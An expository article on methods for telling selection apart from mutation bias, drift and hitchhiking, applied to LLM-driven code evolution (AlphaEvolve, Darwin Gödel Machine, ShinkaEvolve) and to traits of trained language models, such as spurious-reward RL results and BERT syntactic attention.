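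Changing the reward and repeating the run is a test for selection that assumes mutation bias is the same under both rewards. This may not hold when the language model's prompt mentions the reward. Suppose 30 runs reward speed and 30 reward accuracy, and programs that store results for reuse evolve in 25 of the speed runs and 2 of the accuracy runs. With random mutation, this would be strong evidence of selection. But if the prompt mentions speed, the model may add this feature in its first edit in most runs, before the algorithm has chosen between any programs. To avoid this problem, the researcher could use the same prompt in both sets of runs and change only the score that determines which programs become parents.

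Hitchhiking is also more likely because one reply can contain several changes. In the image classification example, the edit that introduced AdamW also increased the number of main blocks in the neural network from three to six. If the new program scored higher, the larger network might be the only reason.

Traits can spread without being inherited, because the model can copy code from one of the programs included as inspiration. A family tree that records only the parent doesn't show this copying, so a trait that passed from one branch to another will seem to have arisen independently in both. The comparison of hopping robots with their non-hopping relatives, for example, would then count one origin several times.

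### What the ablations tested

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system. In AlphaEvolve's "no evolution" ablation, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, so no edit could build on an earlier one. Results were worse on both tasks, matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. Using only a small language model also worsened results on matrix multiplication. Novikov and colleagues report these results as curves averaged over three runs and give no table of final scores.

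Both ablations test the usefulness of the search as a whole. The first removes both the accumulation of edits and the choice of parents by score, so a system that built on random earlier programs might have done nearly as well. The second uses a smaller model, which changes the quality of the variants but leaves selection in place. *EvoMO-SR* (2026), a system that evolves mathematical formulas, replaced the language model's edits with random ones. Accuracy fell on both datasets over five runs, which is again evidence about the source of variation.

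Zhang and colleagues changed the Darwin Gödel Machine in three ways:

| Version | Agent that gets modified | Agent that writes the change | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any in the archive, weighted by score and children | The same agent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive | The latest working agent | The same agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Fixed modifier | Any in the archive, weighted by score and children | The starting agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
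| Greedy | The highest scorer | The same agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The fixed modifier tests whether agents get better at modifying agents, while the greedy version tests whether it helps to build on agents other than the best one. Both still use selection, and neither shows whether selection favoured a particular trait, such as a better tool for editing files.

The version without an archive comes closest to a no-selection control, because each working agent becomes the next parent whatever its score. It made almost no progress, even though the model still received the logs of failed tasks, which suggests that informed edits were not enough by themselves. But this version also cannot go back after a bad edit. Keeping the archive and choosing parents from it at random would separate the effect of selection from the effect of being able to return to earlier agents.

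The results also depend a lot on chance. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the other versions vary as much and each figure in the table comes from one run, a *t*-test gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.06 for the greedy version, 0.04 for the fixed modifier and 0.01 for the version without an archive.

Choosing the best agent by its score on a few tasks also favours lucky agents. The best agent's score fell from 38.0% on those tasks to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, while the starting agent's score barely changed, at 14.2%.

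### Independent sampling at the same cost

If evolution matters, it should beat asking the model for many separate programs and keeping the best. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* by comparing ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

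One method was independent sampling, which generated 2,000 programs from the same prompt. The other produced programs in generations of 20. Each new program's prompt contained three programs picked at random from those in the previous generation that had run successfully. This second method started over after every ten generations.

| Compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
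| Independent sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Random parents | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The comparison is not perfectly matched, because ShinkaEvolve had one run per problem and sometimes used cheaper models from the same family. But each of the simpler methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contest problems, where every method generated 50 programs.

Other studies have found more benefit from evolution. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that choosing parents by a weighted rule worked better than random search or always building on the best program. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open system, reports that a naive baseline needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full method to reach the same result on a circle-packing problem. The prompt may explain some of the disagreement. Gideoni and colleagues reached the best known packing in three runs out of three with ShinkaEvolve's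 default prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one with a plainer prompt.

The good results with random parents show that these problems don't require choosing parents by score. Selection could still have affected ShinkaEvolve's programs, because a search can strongly favour a trait without doing better overall than a search that doesn't favour it.

Researchers can also use independent samples to measure variation bias directly for a single trait. If 70% of the 2,000 programs use a certain optimiser, its presence in an evolved program needs no further explanation. The samples have no common ancestors, so neither drift nor a successful lineage can have made the trait common among them. Researchers can then check whether programs with the trait score higher, although traits that the model usually writes together may be hard to separate.

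Keeping the best program from a sample of 2,000 is itself a round of selection. Even without any evolution, a trait that raises the score will be more common among the winners of many such samples than among all the programs.

### What recorded lineages contain

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected 121 runs of 100 iterations each from four systems. The line of descent to the best program was short, with a median depth of six on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. If edits were equally likely to lengthen or shorten a program without selection, even a lineage in which all six edits lengthened it would give a two-sided *p* of 0.03. Researchers will have to combine many runs to detect a weaker trend.

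They also used a language model to sort every edit into nine overlapping types. Adjusting numerical settings was the most common type, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that brought in an outside code library, 1.61 times for efficiency changes and 1.55 times for changes to a program's overall design. The figure for outside libraries is based on only 104 edits, and this was the only type where the language model's labels agreed poorly with human judges' labels. Two thirds of all edits had more than one label, so the apparent effect of some types may come partly from other changes in the same edit.

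About 30% of the lines that edits added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted, typically five iterations earlier. A line may therefore be in the final program because the model keeps writing it, not because selection preserved it.

To test how repeatable the improvements were, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 edits that had set a new best score and gave the model each original prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. A program no better than its parent could also reach most of that score, so the figure is weak evidence that the improvements were repeatable. The method would be more useful for studying a trait, because if nine of ten replies contain the trait, the model's habits explain why it appeared at that step.

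Some changes made later in a run may have been unnecessary. The researchers took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings with 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program of the whole run. The final program might have improved with tuning too, so the later changes could still have had some value.

Selection can also be weak in a system that chooses parents by score. *Organon* (2026) reports that most of its runs abandoned the practice of choosing parents in proportion to their scores because the scores differed so little. If one circle packing scored 2.60 and another 2.63, the better one would be chosen only about 1% more often. In another Organon run, several workers started before any had finished, and five of seven attempts went to the same parent. None of the five improved it, but such uneven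 family sizes strengthen drift.

A high score doesn't guarantee successful descendants either. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) examined 21 rounds of a search for better training algorithms. Each round kept three parents, and the highest scorer led to the best later descendant in 10 rounds. If score made no difference, we would expect about 7, so this could easily be luck. In pairwise comparisons, the parent with the lower score had the better descendant in 26 of 50 cases. These parents had all already been selected, though, and score might matter more across the whole population.

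### A control that would isolate selection

To separate selection from the model's response to scores, a researcher could run the same search under four conditions:

| Parents | Scores in the prompt | What can make a trait common, apart from luck |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by score | Real | Selection, the response to scores and the model's habits |
| Chosen by score | Shuffled | Selection and the model's habits |
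| Chosen at random | Real | The response to scores and the model's habits |
| Chosen at random | Shuffled | The model's habits |

If storing results for reuse becomes common in all four, the language model's tendency to write code that way is enough to explain it. If it becomes common only when parents are chosen by score, selection is needed to explain it, though the trait could still be hitchhiking, meaning that it spread because it was inherited along with another trait that raised the score.

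When parents are chosen at random, the programs shown to the model as inspiration must be too. Otherwise the model could copy traits from high scorers, which would reintroduce selection. Shuffling the scores is better than hiding them because it keeps the prompts alike, but the researcher must also remove error logs and other feedback that would reveal the real results. Discarding programs that crash is also a form of selection, so the rule for it should be the same in every run.

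Everything else should also match. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) sets suitable rules for its own ablations, including using the same model, starting program, number of iterations and edit budget. Choosing parents at random should need little new code. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) already uses random choice as part of a mixed strategy.

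Even with shuffled scores, the edits would not be random with respect to fitness, because the prompt still describes the task and the model may recognise good code. Removing the description would make the edits less informed, but it would also change the problem the model is solving. The control therefore measures what selection adds to edits made with the task description in the prompt.

No published study seems to have run the full control. Gideoni and colleagues' method with random parents comes close, but its prompts included the real scores. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) instead removes selection and applies a model's edits repeatedly to study how much the model's bias alone reduces the variety of programs.

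### The cost of replicates and the value of one lineage

At $20 a run, 30 runs under each of the four conditions would cost $2,400. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, so the same experiment would cost about $2.6 million. Comparing just two conditions needs at least four runs of each to get a one-sided *p* below 0.05, because with three runs of each, the most extreme result possible (a trait in every run of one set and none of the other) gives exactly 0.05. Those eight runs would cost $176,000. Polyglot is more practical because testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $5, compared with $350 on SWE-bench.

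A single published lineage shows that the system can produce a certain result and which edits came before it, but not how often repeated runs would produce that result. The small number of tasks also makes individual steps hard to interpret. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that weaker agents can be useful stepping stones. But if an agent's true solve rate is 40%, its score on a 60-task test has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a small drop could be noise.

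Knock-outs are still possible with one lineage. One edit in the same agent's history made it check its own work and try again, up to three attempts in total, if it had changed nothing or only test files. A researcher could remove this check and test the agent again. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from about 50% to 45% would require about 1,600 task attempts per version and cost around $18,000 in total. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce the number of attempts needed.

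AlphaEvolve's matrix program, the result of 15 mutations, shows why such tests are worth doing. One of its steps replaces some numbers at random, which is meant to encourage exploration, according to a comment in the code. But the program calculates its main error from the numbers before they are replaced, so the step affects only two penalty terms. The step might help by occasionally relaxing those penalties, or it might do nothing and have spread alongside a useful edit. Novikov and colleagues' ablations removed parts of AlphaEvolve, not parts of this program, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

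## The same tests on models trained by gradient descent

The language model that wrote AlphaEvolve's programs is a neural network, a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent, rather than evolution, set those weights. During pretraining, the network predicts words in a large collection of text. After each batch of examples, gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the prediction error, called the loss, and makes that change. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely.

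Training changes one model instead of choosing among many, so there are no offspring to count. But trained models also have habits and internal structures, and people often explain these by saying what they are for. Such an explanation can contain three claims:

- The model uses the feature now, so removing it would change what the model does.
- Training pressure produced the feature, so it would be absent or rarer if the loss or the rewards had been different.
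- Training pressure favoured the feature for its present effect, because that effect lowered the loss or raised the reward.

A model can use a trait that training did not favour for that use. For example, the trait may have started as a by-product of training and later turned out to be useful.

Several tests from evolutionary runs have a rough counterpart in training:

| Test on an evolved system | Counterpart in training | What it helps to establish |
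|---|---|---|
| No-selection control | Random rewards | Whether informative rewards produced the feature |
| Knock-out | Switching off part of the trained network | Whether the model uses the feature now |
| Blocking a trait during a run | Penalising the feature during training | Which later abilities need the feature |
| Replicate runs | Training again with new random seeds | Whether the feature appeared by luck |
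| Line of descent | Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from during training | When the feature appeared, and what changed with it |

### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba language model built for math, on random rewards. Each answer had a 50% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise got 0. They used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model write a group of answers to each question, then makes answers with above-average rewards for their group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

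Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Without the random-reward runs, the whole 29.1-point gain would have looked like an effect of rewarding correct answers.

The random-reward control removes useful information only from the reinforcement learning. Pretraining had already shaped the model, so the control can't show which pretraining pressures produced the habits the model had before reinforcement learning.

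### A habit of writing Python

One of those habits was to write Python code while solving problems. The model had no way to run the code, so it also predicted the output. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of its answers contained Python, and under random rewards that share rose to 95.6%. Random rewards don't depend on whether an answer is correct, so the habit could spread without being selected for producing correct answers.

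The habit of writing code does seem to help the model solve problems. It solved 60.9% of problems when it used Python and 28.0% when it didn't. It may have used Python on easier problems, but when Shao and colleagues made it begin every answer by saying it would use Python, its overall accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%.

However, more code can explain only part of the gain. If the two accuracies had stayed the same while the share of code rose to 95.6%, total accuracy would have risen by about 10 points, slightly less than half of the 21.4-point gain. In another test, the researchers rewarded only answers without Python. Rewarding the requested answer format then stopped helping, but rewarding wrong solutions helped as much as before on MATH-500, so other habits must have mattered too.

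Two other models show what happens when code is a bad habit:

| Model | Answers with code before training | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Use of code under correct rewards | Use of code under random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | Rose, then gradually fell | Rose |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | Fell | Did not fall |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | Fell | Did not fall |

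In the last two models, the use of code fell under correct rewards but not under random ones, which is good evidence that correct rewards caused the fall. Answers with code were wrong more often, so correct rewards probably reduced its use because code made answers less accurate. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards may also have favoured code at first, but the rise in its use is weak evidence of this because its use also rose under random rewards.

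### The clipping rule

If the rewards are random, their effects on each answer should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the consistent rise in code to clipping, a rule that limits how much training can change the model at a time.

GRPO makes several updates from the same batch of answers. At each update, it divides each word's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Under a common setting, clipping blocks further increases once this ratio exceeds 1.2 and further decreases once it falls below 0.8. It still allows changes in the other direction, so random rewards tend to pull words back towards their original probabilities.

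Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, show why common words are an exception. A word with a probability of 0.85 would have to rise to 1.02 to reach the upper limit, but a probability can't exceed 1. The word can reach only the lower limit, so the bias from clipping can only push its probability up. If the model already tends to write Python, clipping could strengthen that tendency even if the rewards don't favour Python. This is closer to variation bias than to selection.

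When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. Some runs improved and others got worse, as one would expect from drift. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that under random rewards, performance stayed flat with simpler algorithms but could move considerably in either direction with GRPO. In a simple choice problem without a language model, GRPO also favoured options that were more likely at the start.

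Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree with the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of words, and the model often improved without it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping. It compares the sizes of the two parts, but under random rewards the larger part averages out to zero, while a small bias can add up. If independent random pushes are 17 times as large as a constant bias, the accumulated bias matches the typical size of their sum after about 17², or roughly 300, pushes. The two groups got different results from those runs, and they vary so much by chance that many more seeds would help.

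Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. For a group of *G* answers, *n* of them correct, they calculate the average damage as

n(G − n)/G.

With 16 answers, the damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. This damage equals the push towards correct answers that accurate rewards would have given, so random rewards leave an average push of zero, however strong the model is. The formula can help explain why strong models have steadier results, but not why they improve.

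### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B, a model from Meta, did so in 3.8%. Both rates were 0% on LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems.

The researchers then trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards but made only small, unstable gains with random ones, and those gains gradually disappeared as the problems lengthened from 5 steps to 10.

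This makes memorisation a plausible explanation for much of the gain on MATH-500, but the arithmetic problems differed in other ways. Exact answers were so rare that Wu and colleagues used a reward with partial credit. If random rewards help mainly when a model is already good at a task, they should fail on these problems even without any effect of memorisation. A new set of problems that resembled MATH-500 and was equally hard for the model would be a better comparison.

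Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the trained network. They copied the activity of individual layers from a model trained on spurious rewards into the original model and checked whether its answers improved. The results suggested that the model starts to retrieve a stored answer in layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons there raised or lowered performance on the contaminated problems.

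These interventions support the claim that the trained model uses this part of the network to retrieve answers, but they don't show that random rewards favoured it. The researchers also counted a problem as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model may have got some of those problems right for other reasons, such as better formatting.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that, before training, Qwen scored much higher without the standard chat formatting, and that much of its apparent improvement came from adapting to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

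Shao and colleagues found that random rewards rarely helped models outside the Qwen family. Chen and colleagues later reported that they helped a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger model. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, though training broke down soon afterwards. The effect is not unique to Qwen, but this doesn't rule out memorisation, because both the original Llama and the stronger model showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

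### What the starting model contributes

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that memorisation is not the whole explanation. The researchers used synthetic arithmetic problems and two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One checkpoint came from the end of the main pretraining, and the other from early in the next stage, which used more carefully chosen data. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers.

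| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Average gain of the earlier checkpoint | Average gain of the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Because the answers and rewards were identical, the difference between the two gains in each row must come from the starting model.

One lucky run can account for much of an average gain. In the runs with an average gain of 4.5 points, the later checkpoint started at 13.5% and one run ended at 80.0%. The other 15 must have ended at about 13.9% on average, so almost all of the gain came from that one run. With answers from the later checkpoint, the gain was spread across more runs, and leaving out the best one reduces the average gain only from 13.7 to about 11.7 points.

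Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that random rewards can improve a model trained on a narrow set of questions but degrade one trained on a broad set. The narrow sets had 100 questions and the broad ones 10,000, so the number of questions might explain some of the difference.

Researchers also tested how often a behaviour must already occur for rewards to strengthen it, by rewarding models for writing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially had about a 3.5% chance of producing the quotation, eventually learned to write it, but Qwen3-1.7B, which had about a 0.5% chance, did not. Partial credit for similar text can teach a model a behaviour that it almost never produces at first. This resembles the Avida experiment in which EQU evolved only when simpler functions were also rewarded. A behaviour may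 therefore remain rare after training even if the rewards favoured it, because the model produced it too rarely for them to strengthen it.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, calls the cause of the gains from random rewards an open question because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. The cause matters less when random rewards are used as a control. They carry no information about which answers are correct, so such information can't have raised the use of Python in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training runs with random rewards as a routine check.

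### A control with matched rewards

With independent coin tosses, the control's rewards may differ from the original run's in number or timing. Schulz (2026) avoided this in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* with a method from animal learning. Two copies of a model start with identical weights. One copy's rewards depend on its answers, while the other, like a neutral shadow, receives the same rewards whatever it answers.

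In every pair, the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers later learned a new task faster than the copy with borrowed rewards. Copies that had received no reward signal learned about as fast as those with borrowed rewards. The faster learning therefore came from the link between answers and rewards.

This supports the claim that training pressure produced the faster learning. It doesn't show that the pressure favoured fast learning of new tasks, since the earlier rewards were for something else. Faster learning may have been a by-product of how the copies had learned to answer.

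### Suppressing a structure during training

Researchers can also leave the training pressure in place and suppress one feature. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT, an older type of language model that learns to fill in missing words. (Angelica Chen led this study, and Peter Chen led the one on clipping.)

BERT has attention heads, which control how much the processing of one word draws on each of the others. Some heads specialise in grammatical relations. One may connect verbs to their objects, and another nouns to adjectives. The researchers call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

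Earlier studies found that removing these heads from a trained model does more damage than removing others. This suggests that the model uses them. But Chen and colleagues warn that a structure can lose its original function and still be hard to remove, because later parts of the network have adapted to its presence.

In three runs with different seeds, the structure appeared suddenly at the start of a steep drop in the loss from about step 20,000 to step 30,000. Soon afterwards, the models became much better at BLiMP, which tests whether they score a grammatical sentence above a similar ungrammatical one.

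To suppress the structure, the researchers added a penalty to the loss:

new loss = original loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words).

A positive λ discourages this attention, and a negative λ encourages it. They trained three models under each condition. After 100,000 steps, the averages were:

| Condition | Loss on missing words | General language tasks (GLUE) | Grammar (BLiMP) |
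|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure encouraged | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar, but the model trained this way still scored 0.67, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They also say that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities.

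The difference of 0.07 is not very certain either. The researchers report it as significant, but the rounded averages and standard errors give a one-sided *p* of about 0.07. With only three models per condition, one unusual run could change the difference a lot.

The penalty may have affected more than grammar. A verb's object, for example, helps to show what the verb means, so discouraging attention between the two could also have removed useful information about meaning. The lower GLUE score and higher loss are consistent with this.

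Encouraging the structure did not improve grammar after 100,000 steps and made the other two scores much worse. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps slightly reduced the loss, but this benefit faded with longer training. The researchers suggest that the structure competes with another useful strategy, which can develop first if the structure is briefly held back. If suppression lasted too long, the structure did not show its usual sudden rise, even after the penalty ended.

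The experiment therefore supports the claim that some later abilities depend on the model being able to form this structure during training. It doesn't show what normally produces the structure, because the penalty targeted it directly. The loss dropped at the same time as the structure formed, which suggests that training favoured the structure for its effect on predictions, but something else that developed at that time could have caused the drop. To test this, a researcher could take a model from just after the structure appeared, restore only the relevant heads to their earlier weights, and measure the loss. This would be like comparing a new mutant with its parent.

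### Saphra's case for studying training history

In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra, a co-author of the BERT study, argues more broadly that researchers who examine only a finished model can easily invent a convincing purpose for whatever they find. In her analogy, people who saw a bird feeding a cuckoo chick once praised the bird's hospitality. Studying how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved made it clear that the bird was being exploited.

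She gives several reasons why a structure in a finished model may be misleading. It may have been useful early in training and lost its function later, like the human tailbone. It may be a side effect that never had a function. Or it may have been needed only for another structure to develop. Switching the structure off doesn't always show whether it has a function, because this can put the network into an unfamiliar state and cause errors that have little to do with the structure's normal role.

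Saphra later summed up her view for Quanta Magazine (2025) by adapting a famous line about biology: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." Stochastic gradient descent is the form of gradient descent that uses batches of examples. In the essay, she is more cautious and accepts that researchers can establish some things from a finished model alone, such as which neurons respond to a certain property. She also accepts that causal claims require interventions as well as observation.

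A careful intervention on a finished model can be enough to show that the model uses a feature now, even without its training history. But it is hard to see how the finished model alone could show why the feature developed. The same working structure could have helped with predictions from the start in one model and begun as a side effect in another.

### Repeating training and following checkpoints

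As with replicate evolutionary runs, agreement between seeds makes luck an unlikely explanation but doesn't show that training favoured the feature, since the network's design could produce it every time. Differences between seeds can be more informative. Chen and colleagues found no correlation across BERT seeds between the strength of syntactic attention structure and the models' abilities. If more structure meant better predictions, we might expect the models with the most to do best. The result is compatible with the suppression experiment if a model needs only a certain amount of structure. The researchers found some evidence for this when they encouraged the structure, because the models' grammar began to improve before the structure had finished developing.

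Reinforcement learning runs with different seeds usually start from the same pretrained model, so they can't show whether another round of pretraining would have produced the same habits. Shao and colleagues tested ten models, but these came from only three families, and models in the same family probably had similar pretraining data. They therefore provide much less evidence about pretraining than ten independently trained models would.

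Saphra gives an example of why researchers need checkpoints as well as seeds. Her team trained text classifiers repeatedly and found that they fell into distinct clusters, some of which handled new kinds of examples better. The clusters might have been different solutions, or one might have contained models that were learning more slowly. Checkpoints showed that slower learning couldn't fully explain the clusters, because models near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it as training continued, although some others moved to a better cluster.

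*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a wider shift from studying finished models to studying how they develop. In a recent example, Mao and colleagues restarted training from many OLMo-2 checkpoints, much as Ferguson and Ofria restarted evolution from the ancestors of organisms that could learn. From early checkpoints, even correct rewards barely helped. From later ones, correct rewards worked but random ones still did little. From checkpoints after the change to more carefully chosen data, some runs with random rewards also improved greatly.

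Two of the checkpoints had the same accuracy, 3.5%, but in training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other 55%. This supports the claim that pretraining produced a greater capacity to improve, which the accuracy test did not detect. It doesn't show that pretraining favoured that capacity, because the pretraining loss measures only how well the model currently predicts text.

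A researcher can follow a single feature across checkpoints. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, suggest tracking when a concept becomes readable from the network's activity and when a component becomes necessary. If a concept is readable long before removing it has any effect, the model probably wasn't using it at first. If removing a component does harm early in training but not at the end, the component may be vestigial, or another part may have taken over its job.

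Evidence that training favoured a feature for its present effect must come from the period when the feature was growing. Removing the feature during that period should increase the loss or reduce the reward by disrupting the same function it has in the finished model. The feature should also grow less when training no longer rewards that function. If several independently trained models showed this pattern, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

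## What an evolutionary run can and cannot show about a trained model

Tests like these need many trained models, or at least the checkpoints of one model. Few people outside the largest AI companies have either for the most capable models. Evolutionary runs are much cheaper, so people often use what evolution produced to predict what training will produce. This inference would be easy to justify if the two processes were the same, and in one simple case they nearly are.

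### How small mutations add up to gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied the evolution of a single neural network, without a population. Each step goes like this:

1. Add a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Calculate the loss of the mutated network.
3. If the loss has not risen, keep the mutation. If it has risen by ΔU, keep the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise undo it.

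The number β sets how strict selection is. When it is infinite, no mutation that raises the loss survives.

The researchers proved that, with small enough mutations, the weights move on average as they would under gradient descent. The proof pairs each mutation with its opposite:

1. Over a very short distance the loss is almost a straight slope, so if a mutation lowers the loss, the opposite mutation raises it by the same amount.
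2. The two mutations are equally likely to arise.
3. The downhill one always survives, and the uphill one survives with a probability of about 1 − βΔU.
4. The two movements therefore almost cancel, leaving a small average movement downhill.

Averaged over all possible mutations, each weight changes by −(βσ²/2) times the slope of the loss along that weight, which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

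Suppose a network has one weight, the slope is 2, β is 10, and every mutation is either +0.01 or −0.01. The downhill mutation always survives, while the uphill one raises the loss by 0.02 and survives 82% of the time. On average, the weight moves 0.00091 downhill, compared with 0.001 from the formula. With mutations a tenth as large, the error shrinks from 9% to 1%.

When β is infinite, the average step still points downhill, but its length is the same on gentle slopes as on steep ones. In both cases the proof assumes that the same weights always get the same loss, so it doesn't cover scores that depend on chance. The proof holds for any network design, although the design may affect how small the mutations have to be.

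Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 7,489 weights, each weight, averaged over 100 evolved copies, was almost identical to the corresponding weight in the network that gradient descent produced. When mutations were 1,000 times as large, the weights no longer matched.

### What the average leaves out

Networks trained by evolution and by gradient descent can agree on average but differ greatly as individuals. Suppose the loss has two equally good solutions, at −1 and 1, and a ridge between them at 0. Gradient descent that starts exactly on the ridge stays there, because the slope is zero. Mutation pushes evolved networks off the ridge, about half to each side, so their average stays close to 0 even though each of them has reached a solution.

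Even in the sine-wave tests, single evolutionary runs with β set to 1,000 looked little like gradient descent, and only the average of 1,000 runs resembled it. This matters for anyone studying traits, because traits belong to individual networks.

Gradient descent doesn't change weights that have no effect on the loss, because their gradient is zero, but mutation keeps changing them at random. Those changes survive whenever the rest of the mutation does. They average to zero across networks, but the weights in each network drift.

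The number of networks of each kind matters too. If a run with finite β lasts long enough, the time it spends at any one network is proportional to e^(−βU), where U is that network's loss. With β at 1,000, a network whose loss is 0.002 higher than another's gets 14% as much time. But if there are 20 times as many of these slightly worse networks, the run spends 73% of its time among them. It finds them more often because there are more of them, which is also why unselected cellular automata gathered at λ = 1/2.

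The proof does not cover populations whose members compete or exchange genes, so it leaves out crossover, hitchhiking and takeovers by luck. Whitelam and colleagues say these more complicated schemes do not correspond to simple gradient descent. Searches that use large mutations do not correspond to it either, although they can still learn.

This excludes most of the systems in the earlier sections. Replacing an instruction in Avida, or a block of code in AlphaEvolve, is not a small step along a gradient. The mutation that halved an organism's energy supply just before EQU appeared did not follow a gradient, and it would not have survived under the strictest version of Whitelam and colleagues' rule.

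### A population that lasts for one step

Evolution strategies, or ES, are closer to gradient descent, although they use a population. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used one to tune language models with billions of weights. Each step has five parts:

1. Make 30 copies of the model, adding different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on the task.
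3. Rescale the scores so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its rescaled score, average the results, and add a small multiple of this average to the original weights.
5. Discard all the copies.

For each weight, the average in part 4 estimates the covariance between score and noise. The Price equation measures selection with the same kind of covariance, so every step involves selection. But a copy with a below-average score counts negatively, pushing the model away from that copy's noise, whereas an organism can't have fewer than zero offspring. The new model is also a blend that matches none of the copies, so no lineage survives and no variant can take over.

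There is still plenty of drift. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared ES with GRPO, the gradient-based method from the random-reward experiments. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on Countdown, a task that involves combining given numbers to reach a target:

| | ES, 100 steps | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (20.5% before training) | 75.1% | 74.5% |
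| Distance the weights moved | 87.3 | 1.0 |
| Share of weights that barely changed | 3.8% | 88.0% |

If the scores had nothing to do with the noise, the weights would take a random walk. The expected square of the distance would be α²Td/N, where α is the step size, T the number of steps, d the number of weights and N the number of copies. With the researchers' settings, this gives a distance of

√(0.00075² × 100 × 4,000,000,000 / 30) ≈ 86.6.

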